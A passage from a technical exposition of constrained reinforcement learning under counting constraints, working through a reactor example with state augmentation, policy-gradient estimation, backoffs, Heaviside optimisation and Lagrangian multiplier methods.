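The controller can keep the reactor within budget more reliably by counting out-of-band steps as the episode runs. In a 1,000-step episode with a budget of 100, suppose it uses the fast setting until there have been 84 out-of-band steps, then the slow setting for the rest of the episode. This rule exceeds the budget in about 2% of episodes, compared with 47% for the mixture, and makes about 2% less product. A mixture without memory would have to average about 84 out-of-band steps to be equally reliable, and would lose more than 5% of the product.

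**Finding the smallest budget that is enough.** Castellano and colleagues use the remaining budget to work out which strict caps are feasible. They define k(s, a) as the smallest budget with which the agent can safely take action a in state s. It satisfies the recursion

k(s, a) = max over possible next states s′ of [damage on the way to s′ + min over a′ of k(s′, a′)]

The damage is 1 if the transition can cause damage and 0 otherwise. The maximum takes the worst possible transition, and the minimum takes the agent's best response to it. A policy is feasible exactly when it never takes an action whose k(s, a) exceeds the remaining budget. Applying the recursion repeatedly, starting from zero everywhere, gives the right values of k.

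The recursion depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. For the reactor, applying it once for each of the 100 decisions gives the minimum budget of 50. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses a related idea for agents that learn from recorded data. It defines the set of pairs of state and remaining budget from which the agent can still meet the constraint.

Sauté RL, a method by Sootla and colleagues, turns the capped problem into an unconstrained one by adding the remaining budget to the state and making the penalty infinite as soon as the budget falls below zero. If some policy then has a finite expected penalty, the best such policy is also the best one that stays within the budget with probability 1. If no policy can stay within the budget with probability 1, as in the reactor, every policy has an infinite expected penalty and the method cannot rank them.

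In practice, Sootla and colleagues use a large finite penalty, and they prove that the optimal values approach those of the infinite-penalty problem as the penalty grows. The method changes only the simulated environment, so it works with almost any learning algorithm. On a pendulum task, all test episodes stayed within the budget with each of three algorithms, while the standard constrained methods exceeded it in some episodes. This is good evidence of an improvement, but it doesn't show that episodes stay within the budget with probability 1, since even 100 test episodes without an overrun are compatible with a true overrun rate of up to about 3%. In a more complex robot task, a few episodes did exceed the budget.

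On the double pendulum, removing the method's penalty made the agent behave like one trained without a constraint. Removing the remaining budget from the agent's state made it too cautious, and it left much of the budget unused. Raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of bad episodes, but values of 10,000 and more increased it again, probably for numerical reasons.

This method lets one policy serve several budgets. When Sootla and colleagues drew a new budget between 5 and 100 for each training episode, the agent kept within budgets of 40 and 80 better than one trained only on a budget of 60. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) applies the same technique to agents that read text, by including the initial and remaining budgets in that text. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent overruns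 during training.

In the 2024 conference paper *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues apply a finite penalty only to episodes that exceed the budget. They add the cost so far to the state. If an episode exceeds the budget, they subtract λ times its total cost from the reward, including the part within the budget. Otherwise, they leave the reward unchanged. An ordinary Lagrangian penalty, by contrast, applies to the cost of every episode.

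Jiang and colleagues' example has three routes and an average cost limit of 4. The first two routes each earn a reward of 8 at a cost of 5, and the third earns 3 at a cost of 3. With the ordinary penalty, the first two are each worth 8 − 5λ and the third is worth 3 − 3λ, so the agent prefers the third once λ exceeds 2.5. With the new penalty, the third route keeps its full value of 3, so the agent prefers it once λ exceeds 1. Jiang and colleagues require at least a 10% chance of each route, so the agent then earns 4 on average with either penalty. Sauté RL, without this requirement, takes only the third route and earns 3.

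Neither penalty produces the best policy under the average cap, which is to take a costly route half of the time, for an average cost of exactly 4 and an average reward of 5.5. As in the reactor example, the agent switches abruptly from one policy to another at a single value of λ, and the best mixture lies between the two. However, that mixture would exceed a cost of 4 in half of all episodes, so accepting a lower reward does give some protection.

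Jiang and colleagues also prove that the resulting policy meets the average cap for any λ above a threshold. The threshold's numerator is the reward lost by going from no constraint to a cap in every episode, so the threshold is finite only if some policy can meet the cap in every episode. Its denominator is the smallest average amount of the budget that a policy can leave unused in episodes within the cap. If a policy can use exactly its full budget in every episode, the denominator is zero and the theorem gives no usable penalty.

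*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) uses a gentler penalty for processes that run without episodes. The method tracks the accumulated overrun, and the penalty for adding to it rises at first and then levels off. Staying under the cap early can offset exceeding it later. This suits a limit on the long-run average, but the controller can still exceed the cap for a while.

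### When a strict cap is computationally tractable

A designer who knows every transition probability may still be unable to compute the best policy under a strict cap. McMahan and Zhu prove that the problem is NP-complete even with one state, two actions and no randomness. No known algorithm solves NP-complete problems in time that grows polynomially with their size.

The proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. At each time step, the agent takes or leaves one item. The item's value is the reward, its weight is the cost, and the weight limit is the budget, so an algorithm that found the best policy would solve the knapsack problem. With two or more constraints, even finding a feasible policy is NP-hard, meaning at least as difficult as the NP-complete problems.

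A single counting constraint avoids this difficulty. The hardness arises because costs with many digits can add up to a huge number of different totals. A count is a whole number from 0 to the budget d, so adding it to the state multiplies the number of states by d + 1. With a budget of 100, the reactor's 2 states become 202, and McMahan and Zhu's method can solve the enlarged problem with standard planning.

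The same enlargement works for a cap that must hold with high probability. McMahan defines a new cost, which is 1 at the end of an episode if the original costs total more than the budget, and 0 otherwise. The expected new cost is the probability of exceeding the budget, so a limit on that probability is an ordinary constraint on an average.

Strict caps also remove the need for random actions. McMahan and Zhu show that any randomised policy that always stays within the budget can be replaced by a deterministic one that earns at least as much. If every action the policy might choose is safe, the agent can take the best of them. An operator can then explain each action by the process state and the remaining budget, which avoids the objection to random settings in the reactor example.

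Several counting constraints are harder to handle than one because the agent must track every combination of remaining budgets. If each of 30 nodes in a power network has its own budget of 10, there are 11^30 combinations, or about 10^31. Even a single constraint on summed depth can cause a similar problem if the sensor records many digits.

Approximation helps with such sums when the number of constraints is small. McMahan and Zhu round the accumulated cost to a coarser grid and accept a small, known overrun. In tests on knapsack problems, their exact method took about a minute for 15 steps, while the approximate one took about two seconds for 100 steps with an allowed overrun of 10%. If the budget must not be exceeded, the designer can lower it in advance by the permitted error, though this reduces the reward. McMahan later extended polynomial-time approximation to high-probability caps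 and to combinations of different cap types. The number of constraints must still be fixed, and the policy may exceed both the budget and the permitted probability by a small amount.

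## Why is a step function hard to optimise?

Most learning algorithms improve a policy by making small changes to its parameters in whichever direction lowers the cost. A step function gives no such direction. In the reactor with a band of 150 to 160 °C, a time step has a cost of 1 at both 163 °C and 162.9 °C. At 155 °C, a small change in temperature leaves the cost at 0. The slope is zero everywhere except at the two limits, where the cost jumps and the slope is undefined.

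A differentiable model of the process does not help. If θ is a policy parameter, such as the coolant flow, the chain rule gives for the upper limit:

dc/dθ = H′(x − u) · dx/dθ

The derivative dx/dθ, which comes from the model, measures the parameter's effect on the temperature. But H′ is zero, so their product is zero however strongly the coolant affects the temperature. In a simulation without randomness, the count is piecewise constant in θ, so a run with 40 out-of-band steps has the same zero gradient as a run with none.

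### Why policy gradients still work

The cap applies to the expected count, which randomness usually makes smooth. Suppose the temperature equals a target plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 °C. The chance of exceeding 160 °C is 2.3% with a target of 158 °C and 1.8% with a target of 157.9 °C. Each time step still counts as 0 or 1, but a small change in the target changes how often it counts as 1. With less noise, the curve of this probability against the target is closer to the original step. With a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, the same change in the target has no measurable effect.

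The randomness can also come from the policy. When the reactor's controller chooses the fast setting with probability q, raising q from 0.51 to 0.52 adds about 0.15 out-of-band steps per 100. Policy-gradient methods use this kind of randomness. Let τ be an episode, N(τ) its count of out-of-band steps, and P_θ(τ) its probability under a policy with parameters θ. The gradient of the expected count follows in three steps:

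1. The expected count is the sum of P_θ(τ)N(τ) over all possible episodes. The parameters affect how likely an episode is, but not its count, so the gradient is the sum of N(τ)∇P_θ(τ).
2. Since ∇P = P · ∇log P, this sum is an average over episodes, E[N · ∇log P_θ(τ)].
3. P_θ(τ) is a product of the probabilities of the starting state, the actions and the transitions. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, in which only the action probabilities π_θ(a_t | s_t) depend on θ.

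The result is the score-function gradient:

∇E[N] = E[N · Σ ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t)], with the sum running over the steps of the episode

The formula never differentiates the step function and contains no transition probabilities, so an agent can estimate its value from episodes it has already run. The formula can be checked on a single in-band decision in the reactor. The gradient of log π with respect to q is 1/q for the fast setting and −1/(1 − q) for the slow one. The chance of leaving the band is 0.2 on fast and 0.02 on slow, so the formula's average is q · 0.2/q − (1 − q) · 0.02/(1 − q) = 0.18. The overall chance of leaving is 0.02 + 0.18q, which also has a slope of 0.18.

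### The cost of rare events

The estimate is unbiased but noisy. At q = 0.5, the agent needs about 1,260 such decisions to reduce the standard error to 10% of the true value. If both chances of leaving the band were a hundred times smaller, it would need about 136,000.

Estimating the rate of out-of-band steps is hard for the same reason. With n independent samples and a true rate p, the relative standard error is √((1 − p)/(np)). For p = 0.001 and n = 10,000 this is about 32%, because only about ten of the samples are out of band. Reducing the error to 10% requires about 100,000 samples. Successive time steps are rarely independent, which increases the error. If each excursion lasts ten steps, 10,000 steps contain about one excursion, and the relative error is about 100%. A batch of 1,000 independent steps has a 37% chance of containing no out-of-band steps, in which case the estimated gradient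 is zero.

Subtracting a baseline from N can reduce the noise. The baseline can be any constant without introducing bias, because the gradient of log π averages to zero. *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues, 2020) subtracts the average over the sampled episodes. In a 1,000-step reactor episode with about 100 out-of-band steps, this leaves deviations of about 8.5 and cuts the variance more than a hundredfold. It does little when out-of-band steps are rare, because the average is then close to zero.

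Many algorithms also train a neural network to predict the future count from the current state. This reduces the noise but blurs the edge of the band, because the networks in common use are continuous functions and cannot jump at 160 °C. Suppose the predicted cost of a time step rises evenly from 0 at 159 °C to 1 at 161 °C. The prediction is then 0.4 at 159.8 °C, where the true cost is 0, and 0.6 at 160.2 °C, where the true cost is 1. An agent that gets more reward at higher temperatures can settle just outside the limit, where the prediction is too low. New data from there will correct the network, but the plant has to leave the band to produce them. Noise makes the expected future count smooth too, so only blurring beyond that is an error.

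### Sigmoid and depth

A designer can also replace the step function with a cost that has a slope. The sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−k(x − u))) rises smoothly from 0 to 1 around the limit u, and the steepness k determines how fast:

| Steepness k | Cost 0.1 °C inside the band | Slope 0.1 °C from the limit | Slope 1 °C from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 2.0 | 0.0005 |
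| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.005 | practically 0 |

A steep sigmoid counts accurately but has the same flat regions as the step function, while a gentle one gives a useful gradient but a poor count. At k = 10, a reactor that stays at 159.9 °C for 1,000 steps has a sigmoid count of 269 and a true count of 0, so a budget of 100 would rule out a policy that never broke the limit. The sigmoid can also undercount. A time step just outside the limit counts as only slightly more than half, so a policy can be out of range for nearly 200 steps and still meet the budget of 100. Doubling the sigmoid prevents this, because the doubled cost is never below the true one, but it makes the policy even more cautious.

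Smoothing can also make the search harder. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Constrained Affine Heaviside Composite Optimization Problems by a Progressive IP Approach*, say that smoothing works fairly well for some unconstrained problems but easily gets stuck at poor solutions when the constraints contain step functions.

A penalty on depth has a slope everywhere outside the band, so an agent can learn from it by differentiating through a model. But it limits how far the state goes out of band instead of how long it stays there, so the best policy may stay slightly out of band throughout. Suppose each extra degree is worth 1 unit of product per time step, and the penalty is κ times the squared depth. The best temperature is then 1/(2κ) degrees above the limit. At κ = 5 this is 160.1 °C, and every time step is out of band. A penalty proportional to depth keeps the temperature at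 the limit if κ is greater than 1, but not if κ is smaller.

### Tightening the band

Training against a narrower band corrects this. If the penalty starts at 159.8 °C instead of 160 °C, the best temperature in the example falls to 159.9 °C, which is in band. Process engineers call such a margin a backoff. Petsagkourakis and colleagues combine backoffs with a depth penalty and tune them as follows:

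1. They train a policy without backoffs and simulate it. At each time, the initial backoff is the gap between a high quantile of the constrained quantity and its average.
2. They multiply the backoffs for each limit by a common factor and retrain the policy.
3. They simulate many batches and compute a lower confidence bound on the share that stay within every limit throughout.
4. Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far, proposes the next factors. The cycle repeats until the bound is close to the target.

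The step function appears only in the third stage, which uses its value but not its slope. The confidence bound accounts for the sampling error. A test of 1,000 batches can include at most two failures if it is to show with 99% confidence that at least 99% of batches stay within the limits.

Petsagkourakis and colleagues tested the method on a simulated bioreactor in which cyanobacteria make a blue pigment. The controller sets the light and the inflow of nitrate, and must keep the nitrate concentration and the ratio of pigment to biomass each below a maximum. In one case, the equations were known but some parameters were uncertain. In the other, the controller learned from a statistical model fitted to eight batches.

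| Case | Target share of batches within limits | Share without backoffs | Share with backoffs | Final product without backoffs | Final product with backoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known equations | 99% | 51% | 100% | 0.167 | 0.163 |
| Fitted model | 95% | 24% | 97% | 0.171 | 0.153 |

The policies with backoffs made about 2% less product in the first case and more than 10% less in the second. The comparison is biased towards the policies without backoffs, because they made some of their extra product by exceeding the limits.

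Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*, point out that earlier methods of this kind ignored differences between the model and the real plant. They use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction, and calculate the backoff from its predicted standard deviation s:

backoff = s · √((1 − δ)/δ)

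δ is the permitted probability of crossing the limit. Because s is larger where data are scarce, the band narrows most where the model is least reliable. The reward also includes a penalty for uncertainty, which discourages the agent from exploiting errors in the model.

The formula holds for every distribution with that standard deviation, so it is very conservative. For δ = 1% the backoff is 9.95 standard deviations, whereas 2.33 is enough for a normal distribution. If the reactor's temperature had a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, backoffs at both limits would shrink its 10-degree band to 0.05 degrees. Mowbray and colleagues therefore multiply the backoff by a factor between 0 and 1, which they also tune with Bayesian optimisation.

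Tightening the band loses some reward because it penalises time steps that are still within the original band. The methods above are designed to produce batches that never leave the band, which is much stricter than most counting constraints. The tuning procedure does not depend on that requirement, so a designer could instead adjust the factors until the estimated count equals a budget of, say, 10 out-of-band steps per 100.

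### Learning an extra cost

Choosing a margin by hand requires knowing where the limits are and how far the process is from them. *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) instead uses an evolutionary search to find a margin. The work was motivated by results on the Safety Gym robot tasks, where neither Constrained Policy Optimization nor PPO-Lagrangian (a common algorithm with an adaptive penalty) eliminated unsafe steps with a cost limit of zero, even after training had settled.

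Lowering the limit further was not a good solution. With a limit of −1, Constrained Policy Optimization had no unsafe steps but lost much of its reward, and PPO-Lagrangian behaved as it did at zero. Adding a cost for every movement towards a hazard worked fairly well for PPO-Lagrangian but severely reduced the reward of Constrained Policy Optimization.

AutoCost adds to the original cost an extra cost that a neural network with 41 parameters calculates from the robot's distance sensors. The search starts with 50 random networks and trains agents with both algorithms on each, so one generation takes 100 training runs. It keeps the 10% of networks whose agents have the lowest original cost and randomly changes them to produce the next generation.

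The network that He and colleagues selected eliminated unsafe steps with both algorithms in the task used for the search and in three others with the same robot. It assigns a cost to positions close to a hazard, so it acts as a safety margin. A hand-tuned margin was equally safe but earned less reward. Training with both the learned and original costs earned less reward than training with the original cost alone, and training with only the learned cost did not eliminate unsafe steps. With a four-legged robot, the learned cost worked only with PPO-Lagrangian, because Constrained Policy Optimization never learned the task.

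He and colleagues attribute the original failure to costs that only indicate whether a state is unsafe. Their tasks suggest a slightly different cause. Touching a pillar costs 1, but the cost of entering a hazard area is the depth inside it, which has a slope. Neither cost gives any signal before the robot becomes unsafe, and the extra cost provides one. With a budget above zero, such a cost would make an agent use less of it than allowed, by an amount that is hard to predict.

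### The gradient of staying safe

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, derive the gradient of the probability of never leaving the band with the same logarithm as in the derivation above:

∇P(every step in band) = E[G · Σ ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t)]

G is 1 if every step of the episode is in band and 0 otherwise. The formula is the same as the gradient of the expected count, but with G in place of N, and it is also unbiased. However, every episode with an out-of-band step contributes zero, so the agent learns nothing about safety from those episodes. If the count is used without a baseline, the episodes with no out-of-band steps contribute zero instead.

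The probability of staying in band is therefore a poor guide for a process that often leaves it. Under the reactor's best mixture of slow and fast, only about one run in 130,000 stays in band for 100 decisions in a row, and the other runs would contribute nothing.

Chen and colleagues tested their gradient on a simulated agent that had 20 time steps to cross a map with five round obstacles. With a fixed weight on safety, it learned a safe route in 40,000 episodes. When they varied the weight, the slowest case needed 2 million episodes, which is a lot for such a small task. Higher weights made the agent safer but lowered its reward.

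### Heaviside composite optimisation

The methods so far either avoid the step function's slope or replace the function. Heaviside composite optimisation keeps the step function and treats each one as a yes-or-no decision. Its problems have this general form, where v is the list of decision variables, such as the coolant flows planned for a batch:

maximise f(v) + Σ αⱼ H(φⱼ(v)), subject to a · v + Σ βⱼ H(φⱼ(v)) ≥ η

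Each φⱼ is a continuous function inside a step function. For a cap on the number of time steps above 160 °C, φⱼ(v) is the temperature at time j minus 160, every βⱼ is −1, a is zero and η is −d.

An optimisation problem that involves a step function may have no best solution. Ordinarily, a maximum exists if the set of permitted solutions is bounded and closed and the objective is upper semicontinuous. A set is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. A function is upper semicontinuous if its value at a point is never below the limit of its values along a sequence approaching that point. Step functions can make the permitted set fail to be closed and the objective fail to be upper semicontinuous.

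Suppose the product increases with temperature, the budget is zero, and a reading of exactly 160 °C counts as out of band. Then 159.9, 159.99 and 159.999 °C are all permitted, each better than the last, but their limit of 160 °C is not. The permitted set is not closed, so there is no best temperature. If we replace the cap with a fixed penalty for being out of band, the objective drops suddenly at 160 °C, so it is not upper semicontinuous.

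Treating the limit as in band solves the problem for a simple count, but neither convention works for a cap on exits from the band. An exit requires one time step in band and the next out of band. Suppose the temperature is 161 °C now and was slightly above 160 °C one step earlier. This is not an exit, because the process was already out of band. As the earlier temperature falls towards 160 °C, there is still no exit until it reaches exactly 160 °C, which counts as in band. A sequence of permitted solutions therefore has a limit that breaks the cap. Counting 160 °C as out of band causes the same problem at the later time step.

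Zheng and colleagues restore the two conditions with a small margin ε. For every step function with a negative coefficient, they count φⱼ > −ε instead of φⱼ ≥ 0. In the temperature example, the permitted set becomes the closed set of temperatures up to 160 − ε. They prove that the tightened problem's best value approaches that of the original problem as ε shrinks to zero. This holds because each solution of the original problem also satisfies the tightened one once ε is small enough. They extend the approach to products of two step functions, the form an exit takes.

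An integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, can then represent the count. For each time step j, a variable zⱼ is either 0 or 1, and the constraints for the upper limit are:

φⱼ(v) ≤ −ε + M(1 + ε)zⱼ for every j, and Σ zⱼ ≤ d

If zⱼ = 0, the temperature must stay below the limit by at least ε. If zⱼ = 1, the time step uses one unit of the budget, and the first constraint has no effect as long as M is large enough. To choose M, the designer therefore has to know a bound on how high the temperature can go.

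With thousands of these variables, a standard solver may fail to find even a permitted solution in reasonable time. Fang, Liu and Pang (2024), in *Classification and Treatment Learning with Constraints via Composite Heaviside Optimization*, introduced progressive integer programming to avoid this, for problems in which no coefficient is negative. Zheng and colleagues extended it to coefficients of both signs. Applied to the reactor, it would work like this:

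1. Start from a plan that meets the cap.
2. Fix zⱼ at 0 for time steps well inside the band, which must then stay inside, and at 1 for those far outside, which use up budget whatever happens.
3. Solve the much smaller problem in which only the time steps near the limit remain undecided.
4. Repeat from the new plan. If it is no better than the last, leave a larger share of the time steps undecided, and stop when this no longer helps.

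Every intermediate plan meets the cap and is at least as good as the one before. Zheng and colleagues prove that the results converge to a local optimum under certain conditions, including that no φⱼ with a negative coefficient ends up exactly at zero. That last condition is restrictive for controllers, which often do best at the edge of the band.

The experiments in both papers concern classification and the assignment of treatments, not control. Zheng and colleagues, for example, train classifiers that must reach a given precision. To apply the method to a controller, a designer would have to replace the expected count with an average over a fixed sample of disturbances. A plan with 100 time steps and 50 samples needs 5,000 yes-or-no variables, and 50 samples are far too few to check a rate of 0.001.

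The method also requires each φⱼ to be piecewise affine, that is, made up of linear pieces. This holds for a fixed plan of coolant flows if the process is linear. It generally fails for a policy that reacts to the temperature, even in a linear process, because the policy's parameters multiply temperatures that already depend on those parameters. Recomputing the plan at every time step would avoid this problem, but that requires a model of the process, which a learning agent may not have.

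## How do Lagrangian methods enforce the cap?

A Lagrangian method replaces the cap with a penalty for each out-of-range step and adjusts the penalty during training until the agent's count of these steps matches the cap. Each round of training is then ordinary reinforcement learning, so existing algorithms need only small changes.

Let R(π) be the expected reward of a policy π, and C(π) its expected number, or long-run rate, of out-of-band steps. The Lagrangian combines them:

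L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The term λd is the same for every policy, so for a fixed λ the agent maximises the total of r − λc. Because c is 1 out of band and 0 in band, λ is the reward the agent loses for each out-of-band step. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls λ a learned price, which rises when the cost is above the budget and can fall when the policy is more cautious than it needs to be.

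The highest value that any policy can reach at a given λ is called the dual function:

g(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ)

For any λ ≥ 0, the maximum of the Lagrangian over policies is at least the best reward under the cap, because the penalty term adds zero or more to the reward of any policy with C(π) ≤ d. Every such λ therefore gives an upper bound on the best reward under the cap, and the dual problem is to find the λ with the lowest bound. The difference between the lowest bound and the best reward under the cap is the duality gap. If the gap is zero, searching over the single number λ is enough to find the best reward under the cap.

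### Why the step function leaves no duality gap

A designer who knows the transition probabilities can solve the constrained problem as a linear program, in which the objective and all constraints are linear. The variables μ(s, a) are the long-run shares of time that the process spends in state s while the controller takes action a. Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2020), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, write the program as follows:

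maximise Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a), subject to

- Σ μ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d
- Σ_a μ(s, a) = Σ_(s′, b) μ(s′, b) p(s′, b, s) for every state s
- μ(s, a) ≥ 0, and all the shares add up to 1

Here p(s′, b, s) is the probability that action b takes the process from s′ to s. The second condition requires the share of steps that lead into each state to equal the share of time spent there. To get a policy from a solution, the designer divides each μ(s, a) by the total share of time in state s, which gives the probability of choosing a there. The method assumes that under every policy the process settles into a single set of recurring states, as the reactor does.

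For the reactor, let x_slow and x_fast be the shares of time spent in band on the slow and fast settings, and y the share spent out of band. The program maximises x_slow + 2x_fast, subject to y ≤ 0.1, y = 0.02x_slow + 0.2x_fast and x_slow + x_fast + y = 1. The solution is x_slow ≈ 0.444, x_fast ≈ 0.456 and y = 0.1. The controller therefore chooses fast with probability 0.456/0.9 ≈ 0.51 and makes 1.36 units per step, the same result as before.

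The step function is discontinuous in the temperature, but the linear program never varies the temperature. Each state has a fixed cost of 0 or 1, and only the shares of time change. Paternain and colleagues use the same idea to prove that the duality gap is zero for counting constraints with continuous states and discounted totals. Let V(d) be the best reward under a budget d. The argument runs as follows:

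1. Take the best policies for two different budgets, and average their shares of time in each state and action.
2. Some policy produces these averaged shares. Its count is at most the average of the two budgets, and its reward is the average of the two rewards.
3. V at the average budget is therefore at least the average of V at the two budgets. This makes V concave, so its graph never lies below a straight line between two of its points.
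4. A concave graph has a straight line that touches it at d and lies on or above it everywhere else. If λ* is the slope of this line, every policy satisfies R(π) ≤ V(d) + λ*(C(π) − d). No policy's Lagrangian at λ* exceeds V(d), so the gap is zero.

The last stage could fail if the line were vertical, but Slater's condition, that some policy stays strictly below the budget, rules this out. Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* also shows that the duality gap is zero for undiscounted sums under appropriate conditions.

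Averaging shares of time differs from averaging action probabilities. Averaging the shares of the reactor's slow and fast settings equally gives a policy that chooses fast with probability 0.46, because the process spends less time in band on the fast setting. A neural network adjusts probabilities, and the reward and the count are generally curved functions of them. The network may also be unable to represent the best policy exactly. Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting gap is at most proportional to the network's approximation error, but their result does not guarantee that training will find the best network.

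The slope λ* is also the value of one more permitted out-of-band step. For the reactor, V(d) = 8/9 + (14/3)d for budgets between 1.96 and 16.7 steps per 100, so each additional permitted step in this range adds 14/3 units of product.

Paternain and colleagues tested this interpretation of λ in a simulation where an agent had to reach a goal among five obstacles, with a separate 99.9% safety requirement for each. The smallest multiplier, 1.128, was for a round obstacle that was easy to go around, and the largest, 2.835, was for one near the goal. When they removed one obstacle and retrained the agent, the reward rose most if that obstacle was the one with the largest multiplier. The agent did not reach the required safety when they used 1.128 for all five obstacles. Using 2.835 for all of them made it safe but reduced its reward.

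### The reactor's critical multiplier

The slow and fast settings are equally good at the penalty of about 4.67 found earlier, or exactly 14/3, and the dual function is lowest there:

| λ | Best policy | Out-of-band steps per 100 | g(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always fast | 16.7 | 1.667 |
| 4 | Always fast | 16.7 | 1.400 |
| 14/3 | Fast, slow or any mixture | 1.96 to 16.7 | 1.356 |
| 5 | Always slow | 1.96 | 1.382 |
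| 10 | Always slow | 1.96 | 1.784 |

The lowest bound, 1.356, equals the yield of the best mixture, so the duality gap is zero. But λ = 14/3 alone does not determine that mixture, so the probability of 51% must come from the cap.

Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, prove that this pattern holds in general for long-run averages. As λ rises, neither the reward nor the cost of the best policy can increase. The critical multiplier is the value of λ at which the cost first falls to the budget or below. If the cost jumps past the budget there, one deterministic policy is best just below the critical value and another is best just above it. The solution is to flip a biased coin at each step to choose between them. The cost changes continuously with the coin's bias, so some bias makes the cost equal the budget.

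That mixture, f, is optimal because it maximises the Lagrangian and uses exactly its budget. For any other policy u, this gives R(f) ≥ R(u) + λ(d − C(u)). If u meets the cap, the last term is zero or more, so u cannot earn more than f.

No deterministic policy that looks only at the current state can do the same for the reactor. The reactor has only two such policies, always slow and always fast, and their rates lie on either side of the budget. If we allow only these two, the lowest bound is still 1.356, because some deterministic policy is among the best at any fixed λ. The feasible one yields only 0.98, so excluding mixtures creates a duality gap of about 0.38 units per step.

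The alternating schedule described earlier came close to the best mixture without a coin flip. For a single constraint, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that some round-robin schedule is exactly optimal. A finely adjustable coolant valve may also remove the need for a coin flip, since an intermediate flow might use exactly the budget. Whether that flow is as good as the mixture depends on how yield and risk change between the two settings.

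### The learning algorithm

An agent that does not know the transition probabilities has to estimate the count from experience. The basic algorithm repeats three stages:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its count of out-of-band steps, Ĉ.
2. Improve the policy with an ordinary learning algorithm, using r − λc as the reward.
3. Update the multiplier to max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d)), where η is a small step size.

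The third stage raises λ if the count exceeds the budget d and lowers λ if the count is below d. This update is gradient descent on the dual function, whose slope is d minus the count of the best policy at the current λ. The dual function is the maximum of straight lines in λ, one for each policy, so it is convex and any local minimum is also a global minimum.

λ has to change more slowly than the policy. The slope is correct only if the policy is close to the best one for the current λ, and the policy needs time to get there. Paternain and colleagues describe one version that trains the policy almost to completion before each change in λ, and a cheaper one that updates both together but gives the policy a much larger step size.

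Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, gave an influential form of the version that needs less computation. Their method updates a neural network that predicts future penalised reward fastest, the policy more slowly, and λ slowest. The policy learns from a discounted penalty, but the update of λ uses the original constraint, which can be an undiscounted average. This suits counting constraints, where discounting distorts the budget. Tessler and colleagues prove that the method converges to a policy that meets the constraint, assuming that every local minimum of the discounted penalty meets it, but they do not prove that this policy is the best one.

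Their experiments limited the average motor torque of six simulated robots to 25%. For HalfCheetah, a running robot, a fixed penalty of 0.00001 gave 41% torque, while a penalty of 0.1 gave 14% but almost no reward. The adaptive method slightly exceeded the limit, at 27%, but earned a reward of 1,547, a much better trade-off than either fixed penalty gave. For the Walker robot, however, an agent trained without any penalty met the limit and earned 3,364, and the adaptive method earned only 592.

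#### What happens at the critical value

In the reactor example, the final policy can be a poor choice even when the algorithm works. Suppose λ starts at zero, η is 1, and the agent always finds the best policy for the current λ. While the agent uses the fast setting, each update raises λ by 1/6 − 1/10 = 1/15, so λ reaches 14/3 after 70 updates. From then on, the agent alternates between periods on the slow setting and periods on the fast setting. About 55% of the periods are fast, which gives an average of exactly 10 out-of-band steps per 100 and the optimal yield of 1.36. But whenever training stops, the plant is left with only one of the two settings.

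Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore keep updating λ after training. They add λ to the state and train the agent on many values of it to learn the best policy for each. During operation, they update λ from the measured cost, and the agent switches to the policy it learned for the new value. They prove that the long-run average cost then meets the constraint with probability 1, and that the reward is within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where B is the largest possible difference between the cost of a step and the budget. For the reactor, B is 0.9, so a step size of η = 0.01 limits the loss to about 0.004 units per step. The guarantee assumes that some policy keeps the average cost strictly below the budget, that the agent has learned the best policy for every λ, and that the measured costs are unbiased.

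Common algorithms keep only the final policy, which rarely uses the budget exactly. In *P2BPO* (2024), Dey, Dasgupta and Dey trained PPO-Lagrangian on eight simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25 per episode. The final policies' average cost was between 0 and 22 in six tasks, and it was 26 and 41 in the other two. Some of the unused budget is harmless, because a task may not need it, but the overruns show that a multiplier alone does not ensure the cap holds. Changes in λ can also make the policy oscillate during training, and PID control of λ reduces this oscillation.

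### A budget of zero

With a budget of zero, the update rule can raise λ but never lower it, because costs are never negative and so Ĉ − 0 cannot be either. If exploration causes a few early excursions, the penalty stays high even after the agent has learned to avoid them.

Slater's condition also fails when the budget is zero, because no policy can have a count below zero. A finite penalty is still enough if there are finitely many states and settings and some policy never leaves the band, but it may not be enough if the settings are continuous. Suppose the flow can take any value a between 0 and 1, yields a units per in-band step, and makes the process leave the band with probability a². Only a = 0 satisfies a budget of zero. For a large penalty λ, the best flow is about 1/(2λ), which is above zero for every finite λ. Beutler and Ross identify such cases, in which the critical multiplier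 is infinite and the Lagrangian method cannot solve the problem.

If no policy can reach zero, λ rises without end, and implementations therefore impose a ceiling, λ_max. That ceiling then determines the policy. Suppose the reactor gets a third setting, "standby", which yields nothing and has a 1% chance of leaving the band. Standby becomes better than slow when λ exceeds 101:

| Ceiling on λ | Final policy | Out-of-band steps per 100 | Units per step |
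|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Always fast | 16.7 | 1.67 |
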